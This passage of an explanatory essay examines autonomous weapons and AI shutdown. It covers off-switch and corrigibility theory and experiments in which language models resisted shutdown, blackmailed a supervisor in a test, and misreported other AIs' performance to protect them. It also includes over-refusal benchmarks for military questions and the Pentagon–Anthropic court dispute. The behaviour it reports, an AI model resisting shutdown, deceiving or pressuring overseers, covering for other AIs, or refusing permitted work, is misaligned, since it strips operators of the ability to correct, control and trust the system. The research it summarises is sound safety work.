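In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), Rebecca Gordon moves directly from the software incidents to the battlefield. She asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping the constraints armies place on them, then writes that this is "happening already" in Ukraine. Her example is a Russian drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

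That strike is important evidence about autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show an escape. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who say that operators had first directed the aircraft. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators recovered a small computer with object-recognition software from the wreckage. A drone with such software can pick its own target and still be doing what its crew sent it to do. Gordon presents no evidence that this one evaded any limit its crew had set, let alone that it reasoned about one as the OpenAI agents did.

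Even narrow recognition software can be judged by a score that leaves out something important. A network that labels 990 of 1,000 test pictures correctly scores 99 per cent, whether its ten errors are tanks mistaken for trucks or ambulances mistaken for tanks. The software can also learn from coincidences. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in mud, it may overestimate the likelihood that a tractor in a muddy field is a tank. And when an order lists only a type of target, an area and a time limit, the weapon will not check whether the crew of a listed vehicle is trying to surrender.

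Such errors can kill, and in service they are probably a more immediate danger than anything in Hamilton's story, but they don't involve a plan. A recognition network has no representation of an operator who might refuse a strike, and it usually does not keep learning after launch. It could hit a communications tower by mistake, but not in order to cut off the operator's orders.

A weapon built around a language agent could have all of these problems, including the kinds of reasoning seen in the 2026 incidents, but they could not be assumed to occur at the same rates. Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, on exercises whose purpose was to break into something. OpenAI's agents had time, computing tools and hundreds of collaborators. A drone on a forty-minute flight with a few permitted actions would have far fewer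 opportunities to find an unwanted way to reach its goal.

Other differences make the weapon more worrying. A bad strike is irreversible, and jamming may prevent anyone from noticing a mistake in time. Enemies also use decoys and false signals, so the weapon would constantly have to assess whether what its sensors detect is real. It would probably do most of its training in simulators, where hitting the wrong vehicle hurts nobody. If it learned to treat signs that something might be fake as evidence of an exercise, it could mistake real combat for an exercise too. More realistic exercises would make the two harder to tell apart.

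## Would a machine resist being recalled or switched off?

Recalling a drone that has misunderstood its mission works only if the drone obeys. When a machine acts to prevent or delay a recall or shutdown, researchers call this shutdown resistance. A machine could resist because stopping would leave its task unfinished, even if it had no fear of death.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose a drone earns a point for each vehicle it destroys and is likely to destroy three more before its battery runs out. Shutting down now would lower its expected score by three points, so it would score higher by staying on. The same is true of a drone that earns points for mapping minefields or delivering blood. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on helps with so many goals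 that a machine could come to avoid shutdown without anyone programming it to survive.

A machine would not necessarily resist being switched off, even if staying on would help with its mission. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Staying on could then be the worse choice overall.

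The machine must also know that people can shut it down, and be able to resist. Thornley gives MuZero, a program that plays board games, as an example that meets neither condition. The same is largely true of the Phalanx and today's camera drones, and whether they stop depends on their switches, software and radio links. The arguments and experiments below therefore concern a possible future weapon built around an agent.

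### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when a machine would gain by leaving its off switch alone. A robot has a plan whose value to a human, U, could be positive or negative, and the robot isn't sure which. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

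A perfect human would allow every good plan and stop every bad one. Deferring to this human is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, where max(U, 0) is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. That is never less than the robot could get by acting or by switching itself off, and it is more if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot gains because the human's decision gives it information about U.

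Suppose a drone finds an object that may be a missile launcher. A strike is worth +10 if the object is a launcher and −20 if it is a civilian lorry, and the drone estimates a 0.6 probability that it is a launcher. Striking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A perfect operator would allow the strike only if the object were a launcher, so asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

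Real operators make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 6 − 14e. Deferring is still the drone's best option unless the operator errs more than about 43 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the drone would do better to switch itself off.

The result changes when the drone is more confident that the target is a launcher. If the probability of a launcher is 0.95 and that of a lorry is 0.05, striking without asking is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. When the operator's error rate, e, is above about 9.5 per cent, the expected loss from wrongly blocking strikes on launchers is greater than the expected gain from correctly blocking strikes on lorries. Bypassing the operator then has the highest value in the drone's calculation, and in that sense the drone "prefers" it.

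| What the drone does | 60 per cent sure of a launcher | 95 per cent sure of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect operator | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defers to one who errs 5 per cent of the time | 5.3 | 8.98 |
| Defers to one who errs 10 per cent of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |

The drone could bypass even a careful operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs less when more is at stake, and who allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to that person and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the operator would wrongly allow a strike on a lorry about 2 per cent of the time and wrongly block a strike on a launcher about 12 per cent of the time. Deferring would be worth about 8.35 to the confident drone, compared with 8.5 for striking without asking.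 It would therefore bypass this operator, who almost never approves a bad strike but blocks too many good ones.

A machine can be right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a weapon would have to rely on its own estimates to judge whether its operator was as unfit to decide as the toddler. Designers could make the weapon less certain of those estimates so that it defers more often, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. Its confidence therefore has to be accurate, and it can be badly wrong, as it was when the Claude models mistook real companies for parts of a simulation.

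The game also assumes that the machine is already trying to maximise what the human values, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. A drone that earns points for destroying vehicles would learn nothing useful from an operator's refusal and would only lose points. A person may also be unable to process the data fast enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the example of stock trading in milliseconds, and the operator of a ship's gun facing a salvo of missiles would have a similar problem.

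### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

If the machine's goal may be wrong, perhaps designers can add a separate reason to accept shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent a press, and should not try to cause one. Any agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Apart from this, the original agent should pursue its normal goal.

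Rewarding an agent for shutting down on command can give it a reason to prevent or provoke that command, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the rest of a drone's mission is worth 10 points to it. If shutting down on command earns 2, the drone gains 8 by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it earns 15, the drone gains 5 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

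Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives, as long as the reward keeps changing with the value of the mission. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this method, called utility indifference. One of the two failures that Soares and colleagues found in it is that the agent will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that machines it builds or programs can also be shut down. A drone carrier designed this way would have no reason to spend even a second checking that its smaller drones obeyed a recall.

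In the other failure, the agent behaves as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10, even though the coin is just as likely to land tails as before. A drone with this flaw might arrange its own recall whenever a mission went badly.

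Soares and colleagues also find penalties for tampering inadequate, because the agent would look for kinds of tampering the penalties didn't cover, like the drone in Hamilton's story. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button might also try to influence the person who can. Anthropic (2026) recounts a real case in which a volunteer rejected a software agent's contribution to a programming project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

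Thornley proved three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The first covers an agent that plans at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, takes better odds of an outcome it prefers, and cares about tampering only for its results. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and to cause shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome in which it stops.

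This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one. He assumes that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. In his example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts when comparing runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

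His third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to avoid being shut down. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown tonight. Patience is also much of what makes an agent useful on long tasks.

Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if it breaks at least one of the theorems' assumptions. They could train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether it had learned to dislike all tampering or only the particular tricks in its training. They could make it impatient, but that would make it less useful. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead drops the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, and it ignores how likely each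 length is. A drone like this would use its flying time well but would not give up anything to extend it.

Thorstad objects to a side effect of this remedy. In experiments he describes, such agents collected coins in a small grid and could press a button to lengthen the game. They chose at random between short and long games, even when a long game offered many more coins. A commander might welcome a weapon's indifference to how long it operates, but perhaps not if the drone became equally indifferent to enemy fire. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes another remedy, which it claims can be applied to any goal and meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for new agents.

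Thorstad also thinks the first theorem ignores the effect of asking a machine to shut down. His dog would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could show a machine that something is wrong, and a machine that cares about people's wishes would rather not defy it. This criticism is fair, but it relies on the machine caring what people want. He is mainly arguing against the much stronger claim that machines would resist shutdown even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He expects few people to dispute that some future systems will resist in some situations, which would be worrying enough in a weapon.

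### What language models did

The largest set of experiments comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and, partway through, received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The researchers checked whether the model interfered with the shutdown so that it could finish.

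According to Thorstad's summary, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. A sentence in the user's message telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message explained that this applied even if the task was left unfinished, and to 2 per cent when the message put shutdown above any other instruction.

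Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies before the user's message. Some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The lower obedience to system prompts is awkward for weapon designers, because the system prompt is the natural place to put a permanent rule about recalls.

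In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research then gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but did not end it.

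Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate for the physical dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The experiment does show that the behaviour can carry over from a text-only test to a machine that moves. However, the model had access to the software that was supposed to stop it, which a sensible weapon designer would prevent.

In another test, which Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails and then blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Anthropic tested 16 models for this sort of misconduct and said it had not seen such behavior in Claude's actual use.

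### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the maths experiment had a more ordinary explanation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, which counted the model as compliant only if it accepted the shutdown immediately. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs without advance warning and in 84 per cent when the user had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When the instructions clearly put shutdown above the maths and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs.

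It still complied every time when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the maths.

The models' recorded reasoning suggests why they hesitated. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance warning and 89 per cent of the smaller number with a warning. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions. It considered the experiment poor evidence of a drive to survive, but could not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

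A small replication produced similar results. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant ran Palisade's test on o4-mini 100 times. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs that used wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that they too think the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But they said some of the models they tested still resisted when told to put shutdown above every other instruction. They also argued that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find wording that removes a particular bad behaviour. They do not think their own results are enough to explain the models' motives either.

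The two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Google DeepMind's changes resemble rewording the order and removing the competing goal, two of the tests for the drone that ignored an abort order. Both changes stopped the resistance, which suggests that the models had misread the order or ranked it below the task. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models still reason in the way people have worried about for decades, and that an explicit instruction is now strong enough to override that reasoning. On that view, better wording fixes one case at a time. One of the researchers answered that if people can reliably give models such limits in plain language, the worst dangers become much easier to deal with.

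In a weapon, a drive to survive and a drive to finish the task would both lead to a missed recall, and a recall during a mission nearly always interrupts a task. Designers should give recall clear priority, since doing so takes very little effort, but they should not assume that this solves the problem. Even 1,000 consecutive compliant test runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 30 drones in a force of 10,000. That estimate applies only if combat resembles the test.

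### Models that protect other models

An unfinished task does not explain every result. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned job would cause another AI to be shut down or deleted. For example, a model had to grade the other AI's work, and a low grade meant shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI. They learned only that it existed and how their earlier interactions with it had gone.

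All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, for example by misreporting its performance or interfering with its shutdown. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99 per cent, when their earlier dealings with it had been friendly. The presence of another AI can also affect how a model treats its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that adding another AI raised the rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

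When an early version of the study appeared in April 2026, Rogelberg reported that its authors suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the first explanation. It replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job over a low grade, and found no significant difference in how often four models protected the employee versus the AI. The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect in most scenarios but not its size, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

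If this carried over to weapons, it would matter most when they operate in groups. A commander might rely on one drone's agent to report that another drone was malfunctioning. If that agent hid the malfunction to protect the other drone, it would delay the recall. Nobody has shown this happening with weapons, and the office-style tasks in these studies are very different from combat.

These rates are also hard to project onto the models of late 2026, because greater capability does not seem to consistently raise or lower them. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* included a newer model, Kimi K3, which still protected its peers and usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, but in Palisade's maths test the most capable models were among the most resistant.

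### When the recall cannot arrive

In all of these experiments, the shutdown message reached the model, but in war it may never reach the machine. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to accept being switched off because the human's decision depends on whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which could switch the robot off whether or not its plan was good. A jammed radio link is more like the lightning, because the drone cannot tell from silence whether its operator objects.

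Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what the drone should do if it gets no reply. Suppose it may strike only with approval, its operator never errs, and the enemy jams a share j of its requests. For the drone that is 95 per cent sure of its target, deferring is now worth 9.5 × (1 − j). This falls below 8.5, the value of striking without asking, once jamming blocks more than about 10.5 per cent of requests. Beyond that point, a commander who valued the outcomes in the same way would also prefer the drone to strike without asking, so heavy jamming can lead people to remove the approval step themselves, without any resistance from the machine.

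When a recall is the operator's only way to stop an attack, jamming the communication link can keep the order from reaching the weapon. Giving recall top priority in the software would not help then, and only a limit set before launch would end the attack.

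## Do AI models refuse military requests today, and who decides that?

The models in the shutdown experiments ignored instructions so that they could keep working. Chatbots also decline work that their users want done. Soldiers can get these refusals when they question a commercial model, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic went to court over who should control a model's behaviour.

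### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text. At that stage it has little tendency to refuse anything. It might continue a question about explosives with an answer, a second question or an argument from an internet forum, depending on what usually follows such words. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and most of its refusals come from this later training.

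FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, mention two common training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals of dangerous requests, and the training software adjusts the model to make those replies more likely. In preference tuning, the model writes several replies to a request, people or another model pick the better ones, and the software adjusts the model to make replies like those more likely. Much of the effort goes into choosing the examples.

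No set of training examples covers every request, so the model has to generalise. If it has learned to refuse a stranger who asks how to build roadside bombs, it may also refuse a soldier who asks how insurgents build them. The two questions share most of their words, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

Refusing is therefore one possible action a in π(a | h), and training raises or lowers its probability for each history h, which includes the exact wording of the request. Suppose, as a simplification, that each request has a danger score s and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If a bare question about roadside bombs scores 2, the model refuses it 88 per cent of the time. If mentioning a bomb-disposal course lowers the score by 3, to −1, the model refuses only 27 per cent of the time. Someone who put the bare question to ten fresh copies of the model would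 have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

The simulated drones that kept out of red zones followed a written rule, a true-or-false condition that a programmer could read or delete. A language model contains no such readable rule, so even its developers have to estimate how often it will refuse by asking it many questions.

### Two tests of military questions

In March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues tested whether AI models refuse military requests. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. The questions had to be realistic and common, but likely to make current models refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones.

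Among the public models, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest (1.5 per cent, or about three questions). Most failures to answer were outright refusals. Some models also deflected by replying vaguely or changing the subject, which MiniMax M2 did for 21.3 per cent of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to 12.8 per cent, probably because of a separate filter running alongside the model.

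The researchers also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and 1,047 new questions from a list of 62 military topics. Several models behaved very differently from one set to the next.

| Share of questions answered (per cent) | Veterans' questions | AI-written variations | AI-written questions by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 72.5 | 13.9 |
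| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 56.9 | 11.7 |
| Command R+ | 17.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 42.7 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 15.2 | 2.7 |

Grok 4.1 Fast answered more than three times as many of the veterans' questions when it replied at once as when it reasoned first. Command R+ answered far fewer of the veterans' questions than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did, but nearly five times as many of the questions by topic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9 per cent of the questions by topic, although it had written them itself. The researchers had told it to write legitimate questions, and had used it again to remove any that asked for something illegal. Nobody would write a rule that produced this result, but it is unsurprising if the model's tendency to refuse depends on how a request looks.

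The buyer of a military model inherits much of the underlying model's tendency to refuse. EdgeRunner 20B is OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, tuned by EdgeRunner's makers for military use. It answered 3.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, the same as the original. EdgeRunner Medium, which they built on a model from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent. Developers can train refusals away if they choose to, and a version of EdgeRunner 20B altered to refuse less answered 69.5 per cent.

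The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military, and they conclude that armed forces need specialised models that never refuse. This conclusion serves their commercial interest, though the very low score of their own 20B model is evidence against a rigged test. More importantly, they chose questions likely to be refused, so the results don't show how often a model refuses ordinary military work such as summarising a maintenance manual. The scoring may also miss some failures, because a second AI model judged only replies containing a stock phrase such as "I can't", and an evasive reply without one would have counted as an answer. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2, are well behind those on sale in December 2026.

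Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *ARMOR 2025*, where refusals were rare and some models never refused. They turned US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, and put them to 21 models. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct option restates the duties of proportionality and precaution. The best performers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, chose the correct option about 95 per cent of the time.

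GPT-5 Mini answered 3.5 per cent of the veterans' questions but got 94.3 per cent of the ARMOR questions right, so most of the gap between the two tests must come from the questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent content from the ARMOR questions by hand so that keywords would not trigger safety training, whereas the veterans were looking for questions that would trigger it. The ARMOR questions were also multiple choice, with three options each, and picking an option gives an attacker no useful information.

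Some refusals occurred despite the screening. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1, the most willing public model in the EdgeRunner test, refused questions in nine of ARMOR's twelve categories. But Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been badly formatted answers.

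Both tests consist of requests for information, and no model in either test controlled a weapon or received an order to fire. A model that refuses to explain how a mine works might still mark a tank in a picture and pass its coordinates to another program, because that request doesn't resemble the ones it learned to refuse. A correct answer about the law of war also doesn't guarantee lawful conduct. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had recognised that the attack was unethical.

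### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

When an army buys a commercial model, it gets one trained on examples the developer chose. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) is the most detailed public account of what happened when the Department of Defense objected to one developer's terms.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these exclusions as a security risk at the time. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

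That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave a technical reason and a moral one for refusing to remove its limits on Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Testers could in principle check this claim about reliability, but they could not settle the company's other objection, that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

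Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March.

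Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He cited, among other evidence, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion, which records Michael's doubt about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working". Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the executive's questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

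A commander would have good reason to worry if a supplier could do this, but there was little evidence that Anthropic had tried. According to Lin's order, the record did not show whether the executive had doubts about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Michael identified no action to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

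Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin regarded this as an offer to relax the policy. The arrangement would still be awkward in a war, but it depended on people keeping to an agreement and gave Anthropic no means of stopping the software.

### What the two courts decided

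Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged one before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and to update Claude it has to train a new model to replace the old one, unlike with ordinary software. Before any new model is used, the department and outside cloud companies test it without Anthropic's supervision.

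By the end of the case, the government had moved away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It still argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said. Lin replied that the record did not explain why testing would fail to catch such a change. She found that the government had really been punishing the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. One piece of evidence was an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying of the contract talks that "we are very close here".

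The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a 2018 procurement law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive.

Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes another passage about the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

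Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", required deliberate subversion and deceit, which openly enforcing limits the government dislikes does not involve. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts disagree less about how Claude works than their opposite results suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could access a deployed model and turn it off, and the appeals majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied. They differ over whether a supplier's influence on the next version is enough to make the supplier a security risk.

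The majority is right that this influence is real. For example, military tuning barely changed the refusals that EdgeRunner 20B kept from OpenAI's original model. But every developer has the same influence, including those the Pentagon prefers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the time of the break with Anthropic, and in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent of the veterans' questions, compared with 33.5 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were the public versions, and models supplied to the military may refuse much less. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that Claude was unusually likely to refuse soldiers' requests.

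Signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the risk either. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, but a company that accepted the term would still train its models as before. Lin reached a similar conclusion because the government's argument about secret changes would apply whatever the contract allowed.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute supporting the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the planning uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker ground for calling the first supplier a security threat.

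Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggest that Congress had different threats in mind. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

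Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably curb the panel's ruling against Anthropic, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The full court does not appear to have decided by early December, and until it does, the designation the panel upheld remains in force.

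### A contract, an update and a refusal

Both sides in the dispute talked about control of the model without distinguishing between a limit in a contract, a supplier's power over updates and a refusal by the model itself. The three would affect a weapon in different ways. Suppose the drone circling over the road ran on a copy of a commercial language model.

The drone would attack even if the supplier's contract prohibited lethal autonomous use, because the software does not check the contract, which binds only people. Lin's order describes Anthropic's policy for the department as purely contractual, since the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A supplier that learned of a breach could go to court or stop selling, but neither would recall a drone already in flight.

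The supplier could also train its next model to decline all targeting work, but that would not change the copy aboard the drone. The department could keep flying the old version, though the department would then fall behind an enemy with newer ones, which is the majority's point about amber. Or it could test the new version and reject it if it refused too much. A supplier acting in bad faith might hide the change by making it appear only in rare circumstances, which tests can miss. But the change would arrive only with a new version, and the department decides when to install one. This does not let anyone switch off a weapon in the middle of an attack, which was the fear in Michael's memo.

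The model itself could refuse in the middle of an attack. The copy aboard the drone might decline to strike because something in the order or the camera image resembled the requests it had learned to refuse. Nobody at the supplier would have chosen that moment or known about it, and the operator might not have foreseen it. A military that wanted to prevent this would have to examine how the model was trained and test the trained model.

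The court record contains one clear example of Claude refusing government work, and it did not involve weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or even negligent, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented the refusals, because a supplier can sign one in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests.

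## Should a weapon be able to refuse an unlawful order?

Commercial models refuse requests that resemble ones they learned to decline, whether or not those requests are lawful. Some designers want weapons that refuse an order because it is unlawful. Suppose the operator of the drone over the road sees the buses full of civilians and orders the drone to bomb them. A human pilot would have a legal duty to disobey that order. Designers disagree about whether the drone should be built to refuse it too.

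### The duty to disobey

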